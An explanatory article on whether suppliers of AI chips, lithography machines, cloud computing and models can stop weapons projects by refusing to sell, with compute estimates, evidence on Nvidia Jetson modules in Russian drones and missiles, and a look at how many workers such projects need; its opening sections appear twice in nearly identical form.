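# Can suppliers of AI chips and cloud computing stop weapons development by refusing to sell?

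## What would it mean for suppliers to refuse compute to weapons projects?

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised processors in large data centres. The companies that make these processors, and those that rent them out, sell to hospitals, banks, chatbot developers and armed forces. A supplier refusal is a company's decision not to serve a particular customer or use. For example, a chipmaker might turn down an order from a missile programme, or a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing over the internet) might close the account of an army's targeting unit. The refusal may prevent the weapon from being built, or it may only delay it by a few months while the developer switches to another supplier.

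Compute is the processing power that trains or runs an AI system, whether the user owns the chips or rents them. An AI chip is a data-centre processor built for the arithmetic of large AI models, such as Nvidia's B200. Edge chips are the small, cheap processors that run a model inside a device such as a drone, and many more companies make them than make AI chips. A weapons project is any effort to build or improve a weapon, or a system that selects targets for one. The term covers autonomous drones and missiles, military intelligence and targeting systems, offensive cyber tools, and AI that helps design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

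### What the compute does

Training uses data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For example, a program might run a model on many photographs labelled "truck" or "tank" and adjust the parameters until the model labels them correctly. Inference is running the finished model, as when a drone's processor uses it to label a new photograph. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 2.5 × 1.3, and the total number of FLOP in a training run measures its compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most 990 trillion operations a second and that a training run achieves 30% of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need about 78 days to train GPT-4.

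Inference takes much less compute per use than training does. Running one copy of a large model may take only a few dozen chips, although serving millions of people adds up to more compute than training the model took. Suppliers can refuse compute for either activity. Refusing it for training can prevent a model from being built, but refusing it for inference only limits how much a customer can use an existing model, and a single military unit may not need to use it much.

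AI chips are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The same processor can train a car's software to recognise a cyclist or a drone's software to recognise a soldier, so a supplier can't tell from the hardware alone whether an order is military. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* lists drug discovery, autonomous driving, chatbots and fraud detection among customers' applications, and explains that the company serves all its markets with one underlying architecture and different software on top.

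### From the lithography machine to the AI developer

AI chips are made with lithography machines, which project light through a patterned mask to print circuits on a silicon wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML, a Dutch company, says in its 2025 annual report that it is the only company in the world that makes them. ASML could refuse to sell new machines. It could also withhold software, upgrades and service for the machines its customers already own, which might hurt chipmakers more. About 95% of the systems it sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so chipmakers would be able to keep printing chips for years if ASML only stopped selling new machines.

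Foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, buy these machines. The leading foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the logic wafers that do the computing and then joins the logic to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a step called advanced packaging. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC could decline to manufacture a given design, and a memory maker could decline to ship. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), all three memory makers have effectively sold out and the shortage should last through 2027, so a chip designer cut off by one of them would struggle to find replacement memory.

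Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips. It owns no foundry and buys its wafers from TSMC and Samsung. AMD is its main rival in the open market. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei design accelerators for their own services.

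## What would it mean for suppliers to refuse compute to weapons projects?

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised processors in large data centres. The customers of the companies that make or rent out these processors include hospitals, banks, chatbot developers and armed forces. A supplier refusal is a decision by such a company not to serve a particular customer or use. A chipmaker might turn down an order from a missile programme, or a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing in its data centres over the internet) might close the account of an army's targeting unit. The refusal may prevent the weapon from being built, or it may only delay it by a few months while the project switches to another supplier.

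Compute is the processing power that trains or runs an AI system, whether the user owns the chips or rents them. An AI chip is a data-centre processor built for the arithmetic of large AI models, such as Nvidia's B200. Edge chips are the small, cheap processors that run a model inside a device such as a drone, and many more companies make them than make AI chips. A weapons project is any effort to build or improve a weapon, or a system that selects targets for one. This includes autonomous drones and missiles, military intelligence and targeting systems, offensive cyber tools, and AI that helps to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

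### What the compute does

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from data. An engineer might feed a network many photographs labelled "truck" or "tank" while a program adjusts the parameters until the network labels them correctly. Inference is running the finished model, as when a drone's processor labels a new photograph "truck". A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 2.5 × 1.3, and a training run's compute is its total number of FLOP. Sastry, Heim and colleagues use an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 990 trillion operations a second and assume that a training run achieves 30% of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about 78 days to train GPT-4.

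Inference takes much less compute per use than training does. Running one copy of a large model may take only a few dozen chips, although serving millions of people can take more compute in total than training did. Refusing compute for training can prevent a model from being created, while refusing it for inference only limits how much a customer can use an existing model. A single military unit may not need to use the model very much.

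AI chips are dual-use: they have both civilian and military uses. The same processor can train a car's software to recognise a cyclist or a drone's software to recognise a soldier, so a supplier can't tell from the hardware alone whether an order is military. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* lists drug discovery, autonomous driving, chatbots and fraud detection among customers' applications, and says the company serves all its markets with one underlying architecture and different software on top.

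### From the lithography machine to the AI developer

AI chips are made with lithography machines, which project light through a patterned mask to print circuits on a silicon wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML says in its annual report for 2025 that it is the only manufacturer of them in the world. ASML could refuse to sell new machines. It could also withhold software, upgrades and service for the machines its customers already own. That might hurt chipmakers more, because about 95% of the systems ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and chipmakers could keep using them for years if ASML only stopped new sales.

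Foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, buy these machines. The leading foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the logic wafers that do the computing and then joins the logic to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a step called advanced packaging. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC could refuse to manufacture a given design, and a memory maker could refuse to ship. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), all three memory makers have effectively sold out and the shortage should last through 2027, so a chip designer that lost one supplier would struggle to replace the memory.

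Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips. It owns no foundry and buys its wafers from TSMC and Samsung. AMD is its main rival in the open market. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei also develop their own chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Nvidia could withhold its chips, along with software, technical support and its engineers' help in designing a system. It has less control over chips after selling them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, rates new production as considerably easier to track than chips already sold and distributed.

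Server makers build the chips into racks. The leading one, the Taiwanese manufacturer Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), could refuse to assemble or deliver them. Distributors and system integrators then sell the equipment on. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes numerous companies at this end of the chain, and no distributor has a position like ASML's. These companies still matter because Nvidia's direct customers include server makers, integrators and distributors. Nvidia's invoice may name only a reseller, and perhaps only the reseller knows who the end customer is.

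Most AI developers rent their compute instead of buying it. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud dominate the cloud market outside China, with Amazon the largest. A cloud provider can refuse an account, cap the number of chips a customer uses, or cut off a job that is already running. It keeps this power for as long as the customer rents, whereas a chipmaker loses most of its power once it sells the chips. But Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) find in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers hold only billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware, and cannot check details such as the training data without access to the customer's code and files.

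AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are the last suppliers in the chain. They train models and sell access to them, so a developer that refuses a military customer withholds models rather than compute. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, likewise treats renting chips and using a model over the internet as separate things to deny. The distinction matters because a customer who loses access to one company's model can rent chips and run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and whose developer can no longer deny access to it.

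Akimitsu measured concentration at each stage of the chain in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and found fewer suppliers towards the top. Those suppliers also know less about the end user. ASML could stop selling new machines to a whole country's chip industry, but it could not single out one weapons project, because it does not know where a given wafer will end up. The refusal would also affect data centres late, since a wafer takes up to six months to become finished chips. Amazon knows who rents its chips, but a customer it turns away can try Microsoft, Google or a smaller firm.

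### Voluntary and mandated refusal

A supplier's refusal can be voluntary or required by law. After protests by its employees, Google voluntarily withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI that analyses drone footage. The standard example of a legally required refusal is an export control, a law requiring a government licence to send listed goods to certain countries, buyers or uses. US rules announced in August 2022 restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China, and by early 2026 Nvidia described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from competing in the Chinese data-centre market. Nvidia did not want to refuse these sales, and complains that the controls have harmed its competitive position.

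If one company voluntarily refuses a contract, a competitor may take it, whereas a government mandate binds every company in its jurisdiction. But governments seldom order companies to refuse to supply the government's own armed forces, so mandates mostly affect foreign weapons projects. Any refusal to supply a government's own projects will therefore usually be voluntary. Sastry and colleagues doubt that cloud providers should make such choices alone, because providers profit from granting too much access. They suggest that regulators set the rules and providers apply them. That helps little when the regulator and the weapons project belong to the same government.

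### Why compute looks controllable

The case for refusal draws on wider research on governing AI through its hardware. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or people because it can be detected, withheld and measured, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

Compute is detectable because large-scale AI needs a lot of space and electricity. By one estimate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling, though finding a data centre does not reveal what runs inside it. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their operations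 per second, which lets lawmakers set numerical thresholds. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The supply chain is also concentrated, with one or two companies doing most of the business at several stages.

In the comparison, compute scores high on all four properties. Talent scores low on quantifiability and medium on the rest. A trained model scores low on detectability and medium on excludability, which is a reason for suppliers to refuse compute before a model is trained rather than after.

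Sastry and colleagues' argument concerned large-scale AI, specifically frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day), rather than weapons as such. They give specialised military AI as an example of a small-scale use that probably needs other approaches. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP, around a hundredth of GPT-4's total or less. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, warn that limits aimed at dangerous models of that size would also catch harmless ones. The first safeguard Sastry and colleagues recommend is to leave small-scale compute alone, so a scheme built on their advice would deliberately exempt the edge chip in a drone.

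The four properties suggest that suppliers could shut a customer out, but they also leave open whether suppliers would want to. Sastry and colleagues observed in 2024 that compute providers did not seem to use their position for political or ideological ends.

### The argument for refusal, premise by premise

Applied to weapons, the argument rests on six premises, each of which evidence can support or undermine:

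1. The weapon needs much compute, more than the project already owns or can collect unnoticed.
2. The project needs many people, and some of them may refuse to work on it or may disclose it.
3. Few suppliers exist, so few have to agree.
4. Those suppliers can recognise the use.
5. They are willing to refuse and legally free to do so.
6. The buyer cannot substitute in time, whether by switching to another supplier, a different product or its own production.

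The premise about people differs from the others because a project could fail if its engineers quit, even if every supplier sells to it. A large staff also makes a secret harder to keep. The other five premises must all be true. If each were 80% likely and independent of the rest, the chance of all five being true would be 0.8^5, or about a third. But they are not really independent, because a weapon that needs little compute is also harder for a supplier to notice and easier for the buyer to equip from elsewhere. Several premises therefore tend to fail at once for such weapons.

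A government that blocks sales to a whole country doesn't have to identify which purchases are for weapons. US chip controls work roughly this way. According to Sastry and colleagues, the rules are based on who the buyer is because governments cannot reliably monitor what buyers do with exported chips. Blocking a whole country also cuts off its civilian researchers along with its army.

A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain that a buyer cannot bypass soon enough to matter, and that is controlled by few enough parties for them to close it. Even a market with a single seller is not a chokepoint for a buyer who has already stockpiled older chips that can run its weapon.

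### What would count as success

A refusal can succeed in four ways, each measured against what the project would have achieved without it. Prevention means that the project never produces a working weapon. Delay means that the weapon arrives later, which is valuable mainly if the war ends or a defence becomes available in the meantime. Higher cost means that the project gets what it wanted but pays more because it buys through middlemen or runs larger numbers of weaker chips. Smaller scale means fewer or less capable weapons. For example, an army with half the inference chips it wanted for analysing drone footage can analyse roughly half the footage.

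It is easy to overestimate how much higher compute prices would hinder a weapons project. Akimitsu points out that a rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If compute makes up 2% of a missile programme's budget and a refusal forces the programme to pay smugglers double, the total rises by 2%, which is unlikely to stop a defence ministry. If compute makes up half the budget, as it might for a large general-purpose model, the same doubling raises the total by 50%. To make much difference to the missile programme, a refusal would have to cut off the chips altogether or delay them for a long time.

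## How much compute do weapons need?

Some weapons need a million or more times as much compute as others. A developer can train software to recognise vehicles in drone camera images on one AI chip in a few days. Training a leading general-purpose model that can plan a cyberattack or summarise thousands of intercepted phone calls takes tens of thousands of chips and several months. Suppliers could plausibly deny a developer tens of thousands of chips, but they would struggle to deny a single chip, which the developer may already own.

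### Two training runs

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations. A 10^26 FLOP training run therefore needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days. Training an image-recognition model with 10^20 FLOP takes one chip 250,000 seconds, or just under three days.

Published figures roughly support this example. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported training its largest Llama 3.1 model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on up to 16,000 H100s, each performing about 400 trillion operations a second. Developers of the leading closed models no longer publish their totals. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so 10^26 is probably low for a leading model now.

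At the small end, the software company Ultralytics publishes YOLOv5, a civilian detector that draws labelled boxes around people, cars, dogs and other everyday objects. Its largest standard version, YOLOv5x, takes about 206 billion operations to process one image. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per image, and Ultralytics ran 300 passes over a public set of 118,000 photographs. Multiplying these gives about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, a fifth of the figure in the example. Ultralytics says training takes eight days on one V100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2017.

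DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight language model from December 2024, lies in between. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or fragment of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips needed at 4 × 10^14 operations a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
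| YOLOv5x, object detector | 2 × 10^19 | 1 for 15 hours |
| Image-recognition model in the example | 10^20 | 1 for 3 days |
| AlphaFold 2, protein structures | under 10^23 | under 30 for 100 days |
| DeepSeek-V3, language model | 3.3 × 10^24 | 950 for 100 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B, language model | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11,000 for 100 days |
| Grok 4, language model | 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 for 100 days |

These totals cover only the final run, and developers also spend compute on experiments and failed attempts. The small models need few chips even when this extra compute is included. A hundred attempts at the 10^20 FLOP model would occupy ten chips for a month.

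### Drones and missiles that find their own targets

Developers train a drone's recognition model beforehand, on a machine they own or rent, and then load the finished model onto the drone. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains why in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Jamming cuts the link to any remote server, so the drone has to analyse its camera images on board, and limits on size, weight and power rule out the most advanced chips.

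A drone can detect objects in video with a small onboard computer. Running YOLOv5x, an object-detection model, on 30 images a second takes about 6 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX, a module about the size of a playing card, performs up to 157 trillion, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*. That peak counts simpler, lower-precision operations, and no real program reaches it, but the margin is large. A cloud provider can't interrupt the work because the drone doesn't use its servers.

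Even retraining can happen near the front. CSIS describes a Russian system called Mushtra-E, which retrains drones' recognition models on images from the user's own aircraft. Its developer, Kronshtadt, offers versions for field-deployed tactical units, airbases and headquarters. Kronshtadt has a record of promising more than it delivers, so the brochure is weak evidence of battlefield use. Field retraining is plausible in terms of compute, though, because adapting an existing detector takes far less compute than training a new one. Adapting YOLOv5x to recognize seabirds, with 50 passes over 10,000 photographs, would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP. That is about 13 minutes on the chip in the example, or an afternoon on a good gaming card.

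### Nvidia modules in Russian weapons

Russian weapons provide the best public evidence of what such systems carry, because Ukraine recovers the wreckage and publishes lists of parts. Investigators have been finding Jetson modules in Russian weapons for several years. Faragasso's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* reported an older module, the Jetson TX2, in a drone that Russia was already using against Ukrainian armour. Since 2025, investigators have found the newer Jetson Orin in at least four weapons.

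In 2025, Russia was flying an attack drone called the V2U on the Sumy front in north-eastern Ukraine. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine examined it and found a Chinese minicomputer, the Leetop A203, built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, according to Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). The agency also said that the drone searches for and selects targets by itself. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, relying on Ukrainian analysis that found none of the communication parts an operator would need. But UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that operators can take manual control through a Ukrainian mobile-phone SIM card. Russia may have built more than one version. The Chinese minicomputer suggests that the Nvidia module came through China, but doesn't prove it.

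The MS001 is an upgraded Shahed-136, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia builds as the Geran-2. The same Ukrainian agency lists the drone's module in War & Sanctions' *Computer module NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit* (2025), an entry in its public database of foreign parts. The entry identifies the hardware but not the software, and the agency invites readers to send information about the part's origin and supply chain. UNITED24 Media says only that the module "is believed" to enable target recognition. Vladyslav Klochkov, a Ukrainian general, went much further, saying in a LinkedIn post that the drone picks the most valuable target and adapts when the target moves. Tom's Hardware covered his post in *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. The published parts are compatible with his claim but are far from enough to establish it.

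The evidence is better for the drones that Russia has tested over the city of Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. On 6 July one of them exploded near a petrol station and killed three people. Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined the wreckage, and The New York Times published their findings in August. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, the drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of the about six drones in the group was transmitting. The Jetson module was unencrypted, so the examiners could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code showing which kinds of targets it would recognise and attack. An operator apparently sent the drone towards the petrol station, and the software was to choose the final target, such as a propane tank. The drone missed, and The Insider's *Ukraine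 documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that it failed to get around a building near the station.

Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, but the photographs show two other drones. Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The interpretation of the code also comes only from the Ukrainian side. The Insider cites US officials who call China and Hong Kong major transshipment points for restricted technology, but the route these modules took is unknown.

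The evidence of AI in the S-71M Monochrome, a new Russian cruise missile, is more limited. On 12 August, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine reported finding a Jetson Orin module in the missile (*War&Sanctions*, 2026). The agency said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI, and it published no software. HotHardware cites analysts who think the module probably processes camera images for the final approach, but they are inferring this from what such modules usually do.

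Sources disagree about when the module was made. HotHardware reports that its markings give October 2025, but Dovhaniuk's *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile* gives March 2025, based on the Ukrainian database. The Insider also gives March, so the earlier date looks more likely. On either date, Nvidia's partners made the part about three years or more after the West imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia.

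These modules are cheap. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* prices the V2U's module at $249. A German shop sells the faster Orin NX for €685 including tax, according to the Chinese news report *俄巡航导弹惊现AI芯片！英伟达回应* (凤凰网, 2026). The same report puts annual shipments in the hundreds of thousands or even millions. Russia plans to build about 130,000 drones a year by 2030, and a $249 module in each would cost about $32 million a year. The 29,000 data-centre chips in the worked example would cost nearly $900 million at around $30,000 each.

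Nvidia responded to the missile find by saying that Jetson Orins are consumer-grade products for students, developers and startups, that it does not sell them in Russia, and that many resellers offer used ones. "We cannot track products after they are sold," a spokesperson said in a statement that HotHardware printed in full, adding that Nvidia would take "appropriate action" against customers who violate US export controls. A year earlier, the company had told Tom's Hardware that it would cut off any distributor found violating them. That threat matters to a distributor, but not to someone who buys a used module from a robotics student. TechSpot cites an estimate by US investigators that smugglers moved about $17 million of Nvidia hardware through grey-market routes in 2023, enough to buy about 68,000 modules at $249 each.

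Faragasso thinks that some Western parts might be chokepoints because only Western companies make them, and these could include Nvidia's modules. The parts counts give this some support. CSIS found 465 processors from Russian drones in the Ukrainian database that could in principle support AI. US companies accounted for 57% of them, while China was not among the top three countries. But counting the parts Russia uses doesn't show which ones it could do without. CSIS also notes that recognition software can run on other types of processor, usually more slowly. According to Shilov, Chinese researchers who put an older Jetson in a hypersonic weapon acknowledged that domestic chips could meet their military's needs just as well.

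Refusing to sell the module for any military use would affect Western arms makers too. Calibre Defence names Helsing and Skydio, which supply Western armed forces, among the companies that use Jetson boards.

### Intelligence and targeting systems

Systems that store and search intercepted data can run on rented hardware in a data centre, because jamming isn't a problem for them and they can send their results to an officer's screen. Israel's military intelligence ran such systems on Microsoft's Azure. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, makes the same distinction. It says that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions need chips on the spot, whereas cloud computing is more than enough for intelligence analysis.

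Armed forces publish few figures for these systems, but the scale is easy to estimate. Suppose an agency intercepts a million hours of phone calls a day. An hour at ordinary telephone quality takes up about 29 megabytes, so a year's calls would fill about 10.5 petabytes, or about 350 large hard disks. If one AI chip transcribes speech 100 times faster than people talk, the agency would need about 420 chips to keep up. An hour of talk is perhaps 12,000 tokens of text, so a model of DeepSeek-V3's size would need about 9 × 10^20 FLOP to read each day's transcripts. That would take 26 chips running all day at the rate in the worked example, or 260 if the software ran at a tenth of that efficiency.

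Searching the transcripts, or ranking phone numbers by their resemblance to those of known fighters, adds comparatively little compute. The whole system therefore needs hundreds of chips and a lot of storage. That's a substantial cloud account, but a defence ministry can also afford to buy the hardware. Renting saves the ministry from forecasting its needs and building its own data centre.

Suppliers have more power over this group than over drones, because they can close the account while the system is in use, forcing the customer to move its data. Copying 10.5 petabytes takes about ten days over a connection of 100 gigabits a second and more than three months over one of 10 gigabits. If the customer has no replacement hardware ready, the wait for a new data centre could easily be longer. Refusing service here would mostly delay the customer, and by much less if the provider gives notice.

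### Large models for cyber operations

An AI system for offensive cyber work is usually a general-purpose language model combined with tools, such as a command line, and a program that keeps it working through a long task. Writing software and finding flaws in it require much the same skills, so the system depends on the same training run that produces a commercial coding assistant, which takes 10^24 FLOP or more. The model's developer provides nearly all of that compute.

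Running the finished model takes very little compute by comparison. A language model does about two calculations per active parameter for each token, so DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7 × 10^10 FLOP per token. If an operation takes 100 million tokens, counting everything the model reads and writes, the total is about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, less than it took to train YOLOv5x. Language models generate text inefficiently, but even at a tenth of the rate in the worked example, an eight-chip server would finish in under seven hours. At one byte each, the model's 671 billion parameters take up about 670 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips.

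A supplier could still limit how many operations an attacker runs at once. On the same assumptions, ten thousand copies of a model, each producing 50 tokens a second continuously, would need roughly 900 chips. An army needs a data centre or a large cloud account to probe every company in a country simultaneously, although a unit with one target needs only a server.

### How open-weight models remove the training step

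The attacker in this example did no training and used a model that DeepSeek had already trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek published the parameters, so anyone with a suitable server can start from the finished model. Refusing to sell training compute to a weapons project achieves nothing if the project can download a good enough model. Fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised set of examples) can adapt the model to military documents or a particular language with a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training.

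CSIS finds that Russian developers build on Llama and Mistral from the West and on Qwen and DeepSeek from China, and don't try to train large models from scratch. Russia acknowledges in its national AI strategy that it has limited access to advanced computing, so this is partly a response to scarcity. Developers can also start from a trained model for object detection, since Ultralytics publishes trained parameters along with its code.

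The further open-weight models trail closed ones, the more a weapons project gives up by relying on them. Even a long lag hardly matters for a drone's image recognition, because a small detector is enough. It matters more in cyber operations, where defenders can use the better closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get an equivalent tool. A developer that refuses a military customer might therefore hold that customer back only until open-weight models catch up, or for less time if a rival developer supplies it.

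The lag could also grow. Training each new open-weight model takes a data centre. If suppliers refused compute to the companies that publish such models, or if those companies stopped publishing, projects that depend on downloads would gradually fall behind, though they would keep what they had already downloaded. Refusing those companies would also deprive many civilian users of new models.

### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

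For a country building its first nuclear weapon, the scarce input is fissile material, not compute, and no chip supplier controls fissile material. The United States carried out its last nuclear test in 1992. In June 1993, the fastest computer on the first TOP500 list of supercomputers, a machine at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, performed about 60 billion operations a second. A single H100 chip performs 34 trillion at the same high precision, more than 500 times as many. Weapons programmes had built tens of thousands of warheads by 1993 with less computing power than one modern chip provides.

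Established nuclear powers use enormous computers, mainly to check that ageing warheads still work by simulating them instead of detonating them. The United States uses El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which has more than 44,000 AMD processors and performs about 1.8 × 10^18 high-precision operations a second. If AMD had declined the order, the government would have had to find another supplier or maintain its stockpile with slower machines, but it would still have had its warheads in the meantime.

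Chemical and biological weapons need less compute. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues reported that in under six hours, a model for designing medicines had generated 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic. They made none of the molecules, which would have taken much more work than generating the designs. But the model ran on their company's own server, so no cloud provider could have stopped it by refusing service.

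Models of proteins and DNA are larger, though still small compared with language models. EvolutionaryScale's 2024 protein model, ESM3, took about 10^24 FLOP to train. In 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP for general-purpose models, but above only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A run at the lower threshold takes 29 chips for 100 days, which many university departments could rent without attracting attention. To refuse such runs to everyone with bad intentions, a supplier would have to vet a great many ordinary biologists.

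General-purpose language models may also help someone plan work on such weapons by explaining papers or troubleshooting. Like the cyber models, they take a very large amount of compute to train and a modest amount to use.

### Where refusal could still bind

Despite the small numbers above, the most capable AI systems still need data centres, and a government that wants a better model than any published one has to train it itself. The 29,000 chips in the worked example would draw more than 36 megawatts before networking and cooling, going by the earlier estimate for 20,000 H100s. Few suppliers can deliver that many advanced chips, and they would notice the order.

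Russia's targets show how tight this constraint can be. According to CSIS, the national strategy aims to raise domestic computing capacity from 0.073 exaflop to 1 exaflop by 2030. An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second. At those figures, a 10^26 FLOP training run would take about 43 years on the starting capacity and about three years on the 2030 target. The strategy may count high-precision operations, in which case the same machines would do AI training several times faster, but still too slowly for Russia to train a leading model in useful time. The starting capacity would be enough to train the 10^20 FLOP image-recognition model in 23 minutes.

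China is a harder case, partly because its companies can rent chips they can't buy. Tan describes INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that got access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. He relays the argument that these are enough to fine-tune leading models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. That may understate what the chips can do. Even at the H100-like rate in the worked example, 2,300 chips would perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, more than twice what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, and Blackwells are faster. A customer of that size couldn't match Grok 4, but it could train a model that would have been among the best open-weight models at the end of 2024.

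Refusing such a customer would hold back a weapon only if its military advantage depends on having a frontier model, as it may in cyber operations or in analysing intelligence faster than an opponent does. If a 2024-level model is enough, the project can download one.

Suppliers would also have to refuse smaller and smaller orders over time, because developers keep finding more efficient training methods. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, a capability that now takes 100 days of training on 29,000 chips would take 100 days on about 3,600 chips two years from now.

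## How many people does a weapons project need, and can their refusal stop it?

A weapons project that has enough chips still needs engineers. They can refuse the work, leave for another employer, or tell a journalist or a foreign government about it, and each of these becomes more likely as the staff grows. Suppose each person has a one in a thousand chance of disclosing the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of a leak that year is then 1.5% for a team of 15 and 18% for a team of 200, and a leak is practically certain for a team of 12,000.

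The odds that workers' refusal will stop a project depend on how much each worker knows. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, and the historian Alex Wellerstein estimates that around half a million worked on it at some point. Most of them didn't know what they were making. The public found out only after Hiroshima, although Klaus Fuchs and other spies had already told the Soviet Union.

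Few Manhattan Project scientists refused to work on the bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, and historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit for reasons of conscience. In July 1945, 70 scientists in Chicago signed Leo Szilard's petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb before offering Japan terms. The petition never reached Truman, and the scientists had already done their work by the time they signed it.

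### From 12,000 people to six

Many of the Manhattan Project's workers enriched uranium, raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on how enrichment has changed since then. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that would fit in a school cafeteria and enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year.

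Teams behind large AI models fall between these extremes. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists more than 500 authors, DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3 about 200, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 more than 3,000. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in November 2023, when GPT-4 was its leading model. These figures only approximate how many people a developer needs. Author lists can include people who spent only part of their time on the model, and they usually omit contractors who label data and technicians who run the data centres.

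Drone autonomy can take far fewer people. Kaufmann and five colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel reported in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) that their drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift flew itself using a Jetson TX2, the same module that investigators found in Russia's Lancet-3. But it raced indoors, on a course it had practised in simulation, without facing jamming or gunfire.

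| Project | People | What the count leaves out or includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | 125,000 | Leaves out those who had already left or had yet to join |
| Oak Ridge diffusion plant | 12,000 | Leaves out bomb design and the other plants |
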